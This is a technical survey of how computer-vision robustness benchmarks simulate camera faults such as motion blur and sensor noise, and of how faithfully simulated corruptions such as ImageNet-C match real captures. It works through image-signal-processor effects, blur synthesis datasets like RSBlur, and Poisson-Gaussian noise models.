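# Robustness benchmarks that simulate camera and sensor faults: how they are built and how far their results can be trusted

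## How cameras form images and how benchmarks imitate their faults

Robustness benchmarks in computer vision measure how well a model copes with poor images. The model may be a classifier, which names the main object in a photograph, or a detector, which also marks where each object is. Developers mostly train and test these models on sharp, well-exposed pictures, but cameras on cars and robots also produce blurred, noisy and badly compressed ones. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) reports that accuracy often drops by as much as 30 to 40 percent on naturally degraded images.

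Bad photographs are slow to collect and label, so most benchmarks use software to damage clean images that already have correct labels. A *corruption* is a change that lowers an image's quality, was not chosen by an adversary, and should leave the correct answer the same. A *simulated corruption* is one that software computes from a clean image, and a *physical capture* is a degraded image that a real camera produced. Whether a simulated corruption is a fair substitute for a physical capture depends partly on what happens inside a camera.

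### From the scene to the file

Fog, rain or glare can alter light from the scene before it reaches the camera. The lens then focuses the light. A badly focused lens spreads each point of the scene over a patch of the image, which causes defocus blur, and dirt or water on the glass blocks or scatters part of the light. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (Ceccarelli and Secci, 2020) lists ways each component of a vehicle camera can fail. Lens failures include condensation, ice, sand, scratches and flare.

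During an exposure, the sensor adds up the light that reaches each pixel. If the camera or an object moves in that time, light from one point lands on several pixels, causing motion blur. A longer exposure gathers more light, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio, but it also leaves more time for movement. It can also saturate a pixel, meaning that the pixel has reached its capacity and can't record any more light.

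The sensor is a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electric charge. The number of photons that arrive varies by chance, which produces shot noise, and the electronics that read out the charge add read noise. In dim scenes the camera amplifies the readings, and the noise with them, by a gain that the ISO setting controls. Noise is worst in phones, because their sensors are small. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of a typical phone sensor as about 5 × 4 mm, compared with 36 × 24 mm in many larger cameras, so a phone collects a small fraction of the light in the same exposure time.

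Each photodiode sits behind a single red, green or blue filter, usually in a repeating arrangement called the Bayer pattern. The photodiode readings make up the *raw image*, and their values are proportional to the light that fell on the sensor (*Image color correction, enhancement, and editing*, 2021).

A dedicated chip, the *image signal processor* (ISP), turns the raw image into a viewable one. In the sequence that Delbracio and colleagues describe, it subtracts the black level, which is the small false signal that a sensor gives in darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light. It then demosaics the image by estimating the two colours that each photodiode did not record. White balance removes the tint of the lighting, and a further step converts the sensor's own colours to standard ones. Tone mapping compresses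 10 to 14 bits of brightness per pixel into 8 to 10, noise reduction smooths the result, and gamma encoding spaces the brightness values to suit human vision. The product is normally an *sRGB image*, whose pixel values are a nonlinear function of light. Manufacturers order and tune these steps differently and keep many of them secret. Any step can go wrong. For example, bad white balance leaves a colour cast, and excessive noise reduction removes fine detail.

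The camera may then resize the picture and usually compresses it with JPEG, which discards information and can leave visible blocks and ripples. Finally, the data pass through memory, cables or a network to reach the model. A damaged cable or a memory error can scramble part of a frame or lose the whole frame.

### Sorting faults by cause and by appearance

Drenkow and colleagues described this chain as a causal model with three places where faults can enter: the environment, the sensor, and a "rendering" step that covers compression and other later changes. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) extends that model to four stages: environment, sensor and optics, processing and codec (compression software), and transfer.

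Becker and colleagues also label each fault by its main visible effect, using eleven categories that include noise, blur, occlusion and colour change. Combining cause and effect gives twelve groups. Blur shows why one label is not enough. Defocus depends on the aperture and the distance to objects, motion blur depends on movement and shutter time, and smoothing by the image signal processor (ISP) is often the same across the whole frame. All three look soft, but they warn that a detector that tolerates a benchmark's Gaussian blur (a weighted average of neighbouring pixels) may still fail under motion blur or defocus.

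Some faults could be assigned to more than one stage. Drenkow and colleagues list contrast as a sensor fault, while Becker and colleagues put it under processing. Visible noise originates in the sensor, but Ceccarelli and Secci class it as an ISP failure, reasoning that a working ISP would have removed it. Becker and colleagues treat such mixed cases as a matter of labelling convention, which seems right. The labels still help to spot a test suite that leaves out a whole stage.

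### Corruption robustness and ImageNet-C

The usual definition comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Take a classifier *f*, a distribution *D* of images *x* with correct labels *y*, and a set *C* of corruptions *c*. Corruption robustness is the expected accuracy over the set:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big]$$

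To measure corruption robustness, researchers apply every corruption in the benchmark to the test images, measure the model's accuracy each time and average the results. Adversarial robustness is accuracy in the worst case, after an attacker has found the small change, within a fixed size limit, that most harms that particular model. Corruption robustness averages over faults that arise without regard to the model, so a good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other.

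Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They wrote software to apply 15 types of corruption in four families: noise, blur, weather and digital. Each type has a real counterpart. For example, Gaussian noise represents low light, zoom blur represents a camera moving quickly towards an object, and frost represents ice crystals on a lens or window. Every type has five *severity levels*, numbered steps of strength, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set. Where they could, they also added random variation within a level, so that no two images have the same fog, for instance. They saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so images in the Gaussian noise set also have slight compression damage.

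ImageNet-C is for testing only, because it is meant to measure how a model handles faults it has not seen in training. A model trained on its 15 corruption types would look more robust than it is. In an earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), Hendrycks and Dietterich barred training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discourage it and ask researchers who do it to say so. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning a model before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter on the lens, and altered colour saturation.

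The table sorts the 15 types by stage. It follows Becker and colleagues except on brightness. They group brightness mainly with processing, while Hendrycks and Dietterich attribute it to daylight.

| Stage | Faults in real cameras | Types in ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | fog, rain, snow, poor light | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Sensor and optics | defocus, movement during exposure, noise, damaged pixels | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, defocus blur, glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur |
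| Processing and codec | wrong white balance, wrong black level, compression damage | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |
| Transfer | lost synchronisation, memory errors, damaged cabling | none |

Later suites copied the design of ImageNet-C. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied the same 15 corruption types and five severity levels to three detection datasets, and also barred training on the corruptions. *NavTrust* (2026), a benchmark for robots that navigate buildings, adapts several of the ImageNet-C corruptions to indoor views.

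### Why the point of entry matters

All 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are applied to the finished sRGB image, including those whose real counterparts arise in the air, the lens or the sensor. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics* (2025) describes this in causal terms, with a corruption's name and a severity from 1 to 5 replacing the physical conditions under which a camera would have taken the picture. For several faults, the resulting image differs measurably from what a camera would produce.

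Blur is the easiest fault to work through. Brooks, Mildenhall and colleagues (2018), in *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising*, use a standard approximation to gamma encoding, in which a light level *x* between 0 and 1 becomes *x*^(1/2.2). Suppose that, because the camera moves, a pixel receives no light for half the exposure and the maximum for the other half. The sensor collects 0.5, which gamma encoding turns into about 0.73. Software that averages the finished values, 0 and 1, gets 0.5, which corresponds to only 22 percent of the maximum light, so the simulated streak is much too dark. *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* (2022) identifies the mistake as treating the ISP as linear. Colour conversion by a matrix is linear, and *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* (2022) notes that averaging before or after it gives the same result.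 The error comes from gamma encoding, tone mapping and saturation, which are not linear.

Saturation causes the worst errors around lamps. If a headlight is ten times brighter than the sensor can record, real blur that spreads its light evenly over ten pixels still saturates all ten, so the bright area grows. In the finished file, the headlight is already capped at the maximum recordable value, so software that spreads it over ten pixels leaves each at a tenth of that value. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) avoids this by simulating the steps in the order they occur in a real camera. It converts a raw image to full colour while keeping the values proportional to light, then adds the excess light that saturated pixels could not record. It then blurs the result, converts it back to raw form, adds noise and runs the whole ISP.

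The ISP changes both the strength of noise and its spatial pattern. The same gamma curve amplifies a small error in a pixel at 1 percent of full brightness about eight times as much as an equal error at 50 percent. Demosaicing and noise reduction mix neighbouring pixels, so independent specks in the raw image become connected blotches. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) found that noise models built for raw images fit sRGB images poorly, for reasons like these. The simplest way to simulate noise, which is to add independent noise of equal strength to every pixel, reproduces neither effect.

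With fog the trouble is missing information. Fog hides distant things more than near ones, and the standard formula for a foggy pixel is

$$y = x\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where *x* is the clear pixel, *A* the brightness of the fog, β its density and *d* the distance to the object. With β at 0.02 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 82 percent of its own light and one at 100 metres keeps 14 percent. An ordinary photograph holds no record of *d*. ImageNet-C draws its fog as a random cloud texture instead, and *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still blends in a smoothed noise pattern. A *geometry-aware corruption*, by contrast, uses distances, which its makers have to measure or estimate.

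Benchmark designers have practical reasons for working on finished images rather than raw sensor data. The large labelled datasets consist of sRGB files, most cameras do not save raw images unless the owner asks, and nobody outside the manufacturer knows exactly what the image signal processor (ISP) did. Brooks and colleagues showed how to approximately reverse the ISP's processing by drawing the unknown settings at random from realistic ranges. A denoising network trained on such data had 14 to 38 percent lower error on real photographs than the best earlier method. This is good evidence that the stage at which noise is added matters for denoising. It does not show whether the stage matters for recognising objects, since a classifier may ignore differences that a denoiser cannot.

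The alternative is to start from raw files. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) includes RAW-Bench, a benchmark that applies 17 corruptions to raw images from two existing datasets and computes fog from estimated distances. However, its rain streaks and blur patterns come from a general image-editing library, so it does not model every fault physically. It also omits faults that the ISP causes, such as a wrong white balance.

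### Fidelity, predictive validity and coverage

*Fidelity* is how closely a simulated corruption matches the real one in its measurable properties. Checking it does not require running a model. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, compared its artificial rain and snow with photographs of real bad weather. It used two statistics of image appearance for each kind of weather and required their values at every severity level to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real photographs. The paper also states that this check does not show that models would rank in the same order in natural rain.

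*Predictive validity* is how well a benchmark's results forecast models' results, or their ranking, under real conditions. Ranking is easier to forecast, because a benchmark can misjudge every model's accuracy and still put the models in the right order. *Failure or Drift?* (2026), a study of systems that track a moving camera's position while building a map, therefore compares simulated and real faults by which methods fail and how the methods rank, without requiring equal errors. Fidelity to real faults should improve predictive validity, but neither guarantees the other. Crude blur might rank models correctly if only the loss of fine detail lowers their accuracy, and a faithful simulation might mislead if its severity levels are far from those that users meet.

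*Coverage* is how much of the range of faults found in deployment a benchmark includes. ImageNet-C has no transfer faults and no white-balance errors. Research as a whole is also uneven. Drenkow and colleagues reviewed 53 studies. Excluding those that covered all three of the review's stages, 25 tested sensor faults, 9 tested environmental faults and 7 tested rendering, with some studies counted in more than one group. Counting fault types is a rough guide at best, because some faults are common and others very rare, and hardly anyone has data on how often each occurs. Ceccarelli and Secci wanted to rate each camera failure by risk but gave up because they lacked this data.

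A benchmark can do well on one of these properties and badly on another. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) built the ImageNet-ES dataset by photographing ImageNet pictures on a screen with a real camera, a method known as *recapture*. The photographs were taken with the room light on or off and at different ISO, shutter speed and aperture settings. A real lens, sensor and ISP produced every dark or noisy picture in the set, so fidelity to exposure faults is high. Coverage is narrow because the set has no fog, no moving objects and no broken transmission.

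## Simulating motion blur

### Blur as light added up over the exposure

Motion blur arises because a sensor goes on adding up light while the image moves across it. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Real-World Video Deblurring by Exploring Blur Formation Process*, write the blurred raw image as an integral over the exposure time τ:

$$B=\int_0^{\tau} S(t)\,dt$$

where *S(t)* is the signal that the sensor captures at time *t*. The ISP does its work afterwards. Every method of simulating motion blur approximates this integral, and the methods differ mainly in where they get *S(t)*: from one sharp picture, from a burst of video frames or from a 3D model of the scene.

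The length of the blur is the distance the image moves across the sensor during the exposure. Suppose a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view, turns at 30 degrees per second and exposes each frame for 1/60 second. It turns half a degree during the exposure, which at 32 pixels per degree produces a streak of about 16 pixels. Many classifiers, however, take images only 224 pixels wide, and shrinking the whole frame to that width shortens the streak to about 1.9 pixels. Blur that makes a number plate unreadable in the full-size frame may therefore have little effect on a classifier.

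The kind of movement matters too. *Image as an IMU*, a study of how to estimate a camera's movement from one blurred photograph, gives equations for the speed of each pixel. For a camera that turns about a vertical axis at rate ω while moving sideways at speed *v*ₓ and forwards at speed *v*_z, they reduce to a horizontal streak of

$$\Delta x = \tau\left[\frac{v_z\,x - v_x f}{d} - \omega\left(f+\frac{x^2}{f}\right)\right]$$

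Here *x* is the pixel's distance from the centre of the image, *d* is the object's depth and *f* is the focal length in pixels, about 1,663 for the camera above. The turning term contains no depth, so a turning camera blurs a nearby post and a distant tower by the same amount, although the streak grows from 14.5 pixels in the centre of the frame to 19 at the edges. The terms for travel are divided by depth. If the same camera slides sideways at 1 metre per second without turning, an object 2 metres away leaves a 14-pixel streak and one 20 metres away leaves a 1.4-pixel streak.

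### Straight-line kernels

The simulation that needs the least computation starts from one sharp picture and assumes that every point in it follows the same path. A *kernel*, a small grid of weights that add up to one, represents the path. Convolution then replaces each pixel with the weighted average of its neighbours, which smears the whole image along the path.

In ImageNet-C the path is a straight line at a random angle. The machine-learning library yamle, which has an adapted copy of the ImageNet-C code, lists a radius and a spread σ in pixels for severity levels 1 to 5: (10, 3), (15, 5), (15, 8), (15, 12) and (20, 15). It draws a line of 2 × radius + 1 pixels, gives the pixels Gaussian weights with standard deviation σ, rotates the line by up to 45 degrees either way and applies it to the stored sRGB values. The weights make the streak fade towards its ends, unlike the even streak left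 by a camera moving at constant speed. Measured by standard deviation, level 1 spreads light about as far as an even streak of 10 pixels, and level 5 about as far as one of 36 pixels. These figures are approximate for ImageNet-C because yamle replaced the original blur routine.

To produce level 1 blur in a 224-pixel image, the camera in the example would have to turn at about 170 degrees per second. Level 5 would require nearly 600. With a longer exposure of 1/15 second, which a camera might use in a dim room, about 40 degrees per second is enough for level 1. Still, a robot that pans slowly in good light will rarely produce blur as strong as level 1.

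*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* still uses a straight-line kernel, blurring road scenes with a horizontal row of 15 to 34 equal weights. This kernel blurs the whole image equally, which imitates the view from a turning car fairly well. When a car drives straight ahead, however, the blur depends on each object's distance and position in the image. At 15 metres per second, the car advances 25 centimetres in 1/60 second. By the equation above, a sign 10 metres ahead and 500 pixels from the centre of the image is then smeared over 12.5 pixels, a sign at the same position in the image but 100 metres ahead is smeared over 1.25 pixels, and an object in the exact centre is not smeared at all.

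### Random camera-shake kernels

Sayed and Brostow (2021), in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, simulate the crooked path of a hand-held camera with a random walk adapted from earlier work on image restoration. At each step the camera's velocity changes by a random amount, an inertial term pulls the camera back towards its starting point, and occasionally a sudden jerk changes its course. Three settings produce very shaky, back-and-forth and nearly straight movement, and cutting the path short at five different points simulates five exposure times. For training, they generated 12,000 blur kernels for each of the 15 combinations. The software library deepinv, which is used for image reconstruction, includes a ready-made *MotionBlurGenerator* that draws a smooth random path for the same purpose.

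Sayed and Brostow also found a fault in how earlier benchmarks treated labels. A corruption should leave the correct answer unchanged. Blur preserves an object's class, but a detector must also locate the object, and a moving object has no single position. In ImageNet-C and its counterpart for detection, the path can lead away from the kernel's centre, which shifts the blurred object relative to its labelled box. An accurate detector is then penalised for finding the object where it now appears. Sayed and Brostow moved each kernel's centre of mass to the middle of the grid, so that the box marks the object's average position. In some experiments they also enlarged the boxes to cover the whole streak.

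Sayed and Brostow measured the effect in detectors trained on blurred images. They used mean average precision, a score out of 100 that here accepts a box if its overlap with the labelled box is at least half the area the two cover together. Under the most severe blur, training with uncentred kernels lowered the score by up to 8 to 10 points compared with centred ones. On real blurred photographs the difference was much smaller, 34.5 against 35.6.

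A single kernel applies the same motion path to the whole image, even when that path is crooked, so a passing cyclist and the wall behind get the same blur.

### Averaging high-speed frames

Averaging a burst of video frames avoids that problem, because near objects and moving objects have really shifted from one frame to the next. Each blurred image in GoPro, a widely used deblurring dataset, is the average of a run of consecutive frames from 240-frame-per-second action camera video, which imitates one long exposure. A frame from the same run serves as the sharp version.

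The averaging has to take place in linear light, meaning on values proportional to the light received. Finished frames are not in that form, so the software must undo the camera's tone curve *g*, average the *M* frames and reapply the curve:

$$B = g\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g^{-1}(S_i)\right)$$

For a pixel that is lit during half the exposure, this gives the 0.73 worked out earlier instead of 0.5. The error is larger for thin bright details. If a white line one pixel wide on a black background is smeared over 16 pixels, each pixel receives 1/16 of the light, which gamma encoding stores as 0.28. Averaging the stored values gives 0.06, which a display would show as a streak 28 times too dim. Low-contrast areas hardly change. An equal mix of the stored values 0.4 and 0.6, for example, comes out at 0.51 instead of 0.50. The error is therefore largest around lamps, lane markings, lettering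 and other high-contrast edges.

Cao and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake. They filmed 45 raw videos at 940 frames per second, simulated blur from them in several ways and trained deblurring networks on each version. They then tested the networks on real blurred video by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the restored image with the sharp one pixel by pixel. Each extra decibel (dB) means about 21 percent less squared error. For EDVR, the stronger of two networks, averaging stored values gave 29.77 dB, undoing the tone curve first gave 31.06, averaging raw frames gave 31.39 and adding noise to the raw average gave 31.68. Most of the gain came from undoing the curve, which takes one line of code. When only finished video is available, *Rethinking Blur Synthesis for Deep Real-World Image Deblurring* uses a neural network to reconstruct raw frames, averages them and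 applies a learned ISP to the result.

Gaps between frames also cause problems. In the earlier example, the image moves 4 pixels between frames at 240 frames per second. If each frame has a very short exposure, averaging four of them produces four faint copies of every edge instead of a 16-pixel streak. Some datasets fill the gaps with *frame interpolation*, in which software estimates the frames in between.

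The sharp versions also have defects. *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (2026) notes that the supposedly sharp frames in GoPro and similar datasets often contain some blur, so a robustness test built on them would use already blurred images as its clean baseline. *Revisiting Ground-Truth Synthesis from High-Speed Video* (2026) found that when a blurred image is made from an even number of frames, the midpoint of the exposure falls between two frames, so either one is slightly out of place as the sharp version. On blur 10 to 12 pixels long, the median offset was 0.75 pixels. This matters when a network has to restore every pixel, but it is too small to affect most object detection.

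Makers of these datasets have usually judged realism by eye or with measures of visual similarity. *iPhoneBlur* (2026), a phone deblurring benchmark that averages in linear light, also compares how strongly its blur and real camera blur suppress fine detail. *Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras* (2025), a study of systems that recognise places, compared simulated and real exposures more directly. It ran trials with 10-second exposures simulated by averaging 150 frames, then repeated them with real long exposures, because averaging produces a smoother signal than a real camera does.

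### RSBlur: real and simulated blur of the same scene

To find out which differences matter, researchers need real and simulated blur of the same moment. Jaesung Rim and colleagues captured the images for this in *Realistic Blur Synthesis for Learning Image Deblurring* by mounting two camera modules behind one lens. A beam splitter, a partly reflecting piece of glass, sends the same view to both. One module takes a single 0.1-second exposure through a filter that passes 5 percent of the light. During that time, the other takes nine sharp pictures of 0.005 seconds each, and the fifth, at the midpoint, is the correct answer for deblurring. Rim and colleagues held the rig by hand outdoors and collected 13,358 blurred images of 697 scenes for the dataset, called RSBlur.

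They then simulated blur from the sharp pictures in different ways, trained the same deblurring network on each version, and tested each trained network on 3,360 real blurred images from scenes it had not seen.

| Training data | PSNR on real blur (dB) |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging of stored values | 30.12 |
| Averaging in linear light | 30.90 |
| Linear light, Gaussian noise | 31.69 |
| Linear light, frame interpolation, no noise | 30.20 |
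| Linear light, frame interpolation, Gaussian noise | 31.77 |
| The same with simulated saturation | 31.83 |
| Full pipeline, with sensor noise and ISP | 32.06 |
| Real blurred images | 32.53 |

Frame interpolation makes the streaks smoother and more lifelike, but on its own it lowered the score from 30.90 to 30.20 dB. Rim and colleagues traced the drop to noise. Averaging *n* frames with independent noise divides the noise variance by *n*, as Cao and colleagues prove, and interpolation raised the number of frames from 9 to 65. Interpolated frames share noise with their neighbours, so the reduction is smaller than 65-fold, but the simulated images still became much cleaner than real ones. A network trained on them had not learned to handle blur and noise together. Once Rim and colleagues added Gaussian noise, interpolation helped slightly, raising the score from 31.69 to 31.77 dB.

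Cao and colleagues also found that interpolation made results worse, by 1.1 to 2.5 dB, but they attributed this to errors in the estimated frames. They added no noise in that comparison, so the loss of noise may explain part of their result too.

The full pipeline brightens areas where the sharp frames had saturated pixels, by a random amount because those frames don't record how bright the light really was. It then converts the image back to raw form, adds noise that depends partly on brightness, and runs the ISP. The full pipeline closes 80 percent of the gap between plain averaging and real training data, a gain of 1.94 dB. The two easiest corrections, linear light and Gaussian noise, account for 1.57 dB of that.

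Rim and colleagues next applied their methods to the GoPro frames and tested the trained network on two other sets of real blur: RealBlur, taken with a Sony A7R3, and BSD, taken with a machine-vision camera. With Gaussian noise and simulated saturation, the network scored 29.95 dB on RealBlur and 31.41 dB on BSD. When they replaced the generic noise and tone curve with settings measured from the Sony camera, the score on RealBlur rose to 30.32 dB, but the score on BSD fell to 30.48 dB because BSD's camera has different noise and processing. Real training data also transferred poorly between cameras. A network trained on BSD scored 28.66 dB on RealBlur, slightly below the 28.79 dB of one trained on plainly averaged GoPro frames. Tuning a simulation to one camera can therefore make it a worse model of another.

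The same experiments give some support to simple kernels. When Rim and colleagues replaced frame averaging with random camera-shake kernels but kept the Sony settings and the rest of the pipeline, the score on RealBlur was 30.75, almost equal to the 30.79 from real training data. On BSD, the kernels scored 29.72, below the 30.48 from averaging. Kernels probably work well on RealBlur because its half-second exposures contain mostly hand shake, which a kernel describes well. For that kind of blur, handling light, saturation and noise correctly seems to matter more than where the motion path comes from.

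Datasets made by simply averaging frames, such as GoPro, are still common. *RealVDeblur* (2026) reports that video deblurring methods trained on GoPro lose much of their quality on real blur, but it compares whole methods, so differences between the networks may contribute to the drop.

### From deblurring scores to recognition

These decibel figures all measure how useful simulated blur is for training deblurring networks, whereas a robustness benchmark uses it to test recognition. As with denoising, errors that lower a restoration network's score may not affect a classifier. Researchers could help settle this by running classifiers on RSBlur's real blurred images and on each simulated version of them, then comparing the accuracies and rankings. The images have no object labels, but a strong model's predictions on the sharp versions could be used instead.

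Sayed and Brostow used this kind of substitute label for detection. They ran an accurate detector on the sharp images of three deblurring datasets and treated its boxes as correct. RealBlur contains physically captured blur, while the blur in GoPro and REDS comes from averaged frames. On RealBlur, an ordinary detector scored 42.4 on sharp images and 29.0 on blurred ones. Training it on images blurred with random kernels raised the blurred score to 35.6, recovering about half of the loss, but lowered the sharp score to 40.9. Training on simulated blur can therefore improve detection under real blur.

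Sayed and Brostow also tried running a deblurring network, trained on GoPro, before the ordinary detector. This raised the score from 24.4 to 31.8 on the simulated blur of REDS, but made almost no difference on the real blur of RealBlur (28.8 against 29.0). Someone who had tested only on REDS would have adopted a slow extra step that gained nothing on real photographs. The two datasets also differ in scenes and cameras, so the type of blur may not be the only reason for the different results. On GoPro, the same step reduced the score to 2.2 and did heavy damage even to sharp frames, which is puzzling because the network was trained on that dataset. Even so, this comparison is more relevant to benchmarks than any PSNR score, because it tests whether a gain on simulated blur carries over to real blur.

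Some newer recognition tests include real blur. *DINO-Detect* (2025) tests models that distinguish AI-generated images from photographs, and its benchmark pairs 3,500 generated images that have simulated blur with 3,500 photographs that have real blur. A model could therefore score well by learning to tell simulated blur from real blur instead of recognising generated images. Applying both kinds of blur to both classes would remove this shortcut.

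### Geometry-aware blur

Averaged video captures the effect of distance, but it requires new filming, and most labelled datasets consist of single photographs. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues estimate the scene's geometry instead. They use a depth map to turn a photograph into a point cloud, a set of coloured points in 3D space. They then move a virtual camera along a short path through the scene and render the view at each step. An inpainting method fills the gaps that open where near objects had hidden the background with plausible content. Combining the views gives a blur in which near objects smear more than far ones. One version moves the camera parallel to the image, and another moves it forwards or backwards, which creates a blur that a single kernel cannot reproduce.

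For datasets without depth measurements, such as ImageNet, a neural network called MiDaS estimates the depth. *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition* describes the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-3DCC, as exposing weaknesses that ImageNet-C misses. Kar and colleagues report that models behave broadly alike on the two benchmarks, with some exceptions. On ImageNet-C, a model trained with adversarial noise beats one trained with AugMix, a method that mixes several altered copies of each training image. On ImageNet-3DCC, the two models perform about equally. These scores average over many corruptions, so they do not show whether the more realistic motion blur affected the results.

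The strength of the blur is based less on physics than its shape is. Kar and colleagues adjusted each severity level until the images were, on average, as similar to their originals, as measured by SSIM, as images at the same level of ImageNet-C. The levels therefore take their strengths from ImageNet-C rather than from chosen camera speeds or exposure times.

Their realism checks do not cover motion blur either. They compared their defocus effect with one made in Adobe After Effects, a commercial editing program, and found that a model's errors on the two correlated at 0.80. For defocus and fog, they also compared corruptions made from estimated depth with those made from true depth, and found a correlation of 0.79. Their motion blur is supported only by its geometry, which is sound when nothing in the scene moves except the camera.

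### Moving objects and rolling shutters

A point cloud made from one photograph contains no information about which objects were moving. *NightIQA* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge the quality of night photographs, therefore adds movement artificially. Its software cuts out one object, converts it to linear light, averages copies of it along a path and pastes the result over the sharp background. The path's length depends on the object's size in the image, which is a reasonable shortcut because distance reduces both apparent size and apparent speed. A separate check rejects images in which the blur falls on something that cannot move, such as a building.

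For *BOCCHI*, Chen et al. (2026) collected 633 real photographs with blur in only part of the frame and had people outline the blurred regions. The dataset tests whether software can find the blur, so it gives no direct evidence about how well software recognises the objects. Another option is full 3D simulation, which requires someone to build a 3D model of the scene first. *DiffPhysCam* (2025), a camera simulator for robotics, traces rays of light at random moments during the exposure, which handles moving cameras and moving objects in the same way. It also adjusts the effective exposure time through a calibrated setting.

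Nearly all these methods also assume that the whole sensor is exposed at once. Many cameras have a *rolling shutter*, which exposes and reads the rows of the image one after another. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) gives the time needed for a frame as

$$t_{\text{frame}} = N\,t_{\text{row}} + t_{\text{exposure}}$$

where *N* is the number of rows and *t*_row the time to read one row. Suppose the camera that turns at 30 degrees per second takes 20 milliseconds to read all its rows. Its image moves about 19 pixels in that time, so a vertical post leans by 19 pixels from top to bottom, which is more than the 16 pixels of blur. A shorter exposure would remove the blur and leave the lean. Objects that move in line with the readout appear stretched or shortened instead. *Correction of the influence of rolling shutter detectors on determining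 the velocity* (2026) deals with this problem in meteor cameras, where it distorts the measured speed.

A single blur kernel cannot reproduce the lean caused by a rolling shutter, because it applies the same blur to every row. High-speed video can reproduce it if the software averages a slightly later group of frames for each successive row. ImageNet-C has no rolling-shutter corruption, so a good score on its motion blur does not show that a model can recognize leaning or stretched objects.

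## Simulating sensor noise

### Where the noise comes from

*Shot noise* is the random variation in how many photons reach a pixel. It occurs even under perfectly steady light, and better electronics can't remove it. Detected photons free electrons in the photodiode, and the number of electrons follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the average is *N* electrons, the actual count therefore typically differs from it by about √*N*.

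The electronics also add noise. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (Wei, Fu and colleagues, 2021) divides it into three parts. *Read noise* combines errors in the circuits that measure the charge with random variation in the number of electrons freed by heat. *Row noise* is an offset shared by all the pixels in a row, and it appears as horizontal bands in dark pictures. *Quantization noise* is the rounding error from turning a voltage into a whole number. If a 12-bit sensor reaches its maximum value at 2,000 electrons, one step is about half an electron and the typical rounding error is 0.14 electrons, which rarely matters. In extreme darkness, Wei and colleagues also found a *colour bias*, a small constant offset that differs between the red, green and blue pixels and tints the picture once the camera amplifies it.

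Shot noise and read noise are independent, so their variances add. With read noise of 3 electrons, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{N}{\sqrt{N+3^2}}$$

which gives about 31 at 1,000 electrons and 2.3 at 10. Read noise makes up less than 1 percent of the variance at 1,000 electrons but 47 percent at 10, so the quality of the electronics matters mainly in shadows and dark scenes.

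A raw file stores the electron count multiplied by a gain *K*, which rises with the ISO setting. An average of *N* electrons therefore gives a raw value of μ = *KN* with a shot-noise variance of *K*²*N*, or *K*μ. Adding the noise that does not depend on light gives the *Poisson-Gaussian model*:

$$\sigma^2 = a\mu + b$$

The noise variance grows linearly with the signal *x*, as *ax* + *b*, where *a* is the gain and *b* is the variance that remains in complete darkness. Many simulators replace the Poisson part of the noise with a Gaussian of the same variance. *NeRF in the Dark* (2021) describes this approximation as a good fit, but it becomes poor when only a few electrons arrive.

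### How processing changes the noise

Benchmarks usually add independent Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel and colour channel of the sRGB image, whereas real noise passes through the ISP first. The table shows how gamma encoding alone changes the strength of real noise, using the earlier example of a sensor that reaches its maximum at 2,000 electrons and the same exponent of 1/2.2.

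| Light collected (electrons) | Noise in the raw image (electrons) | Signal-to-noise ratio | Noise after gamma encoding (levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31.8 | 31 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 4.5 |

In the raw image, the bright pixel has seven times as much noise as the dark one, but after encoding it has less noise than the dark one. The gamma curve is close to a square root, so it almost cancels the growth of shot noise with brightness, but it greatly amplifies read noise in the shadows. Adding equal noise everywhere therefore imitates the brighter areas of this example tolerably well but is too weak in the shadows. Drawing Poisson noise from the finished pixel values is less accurate because it makes the bright areas noisiest.

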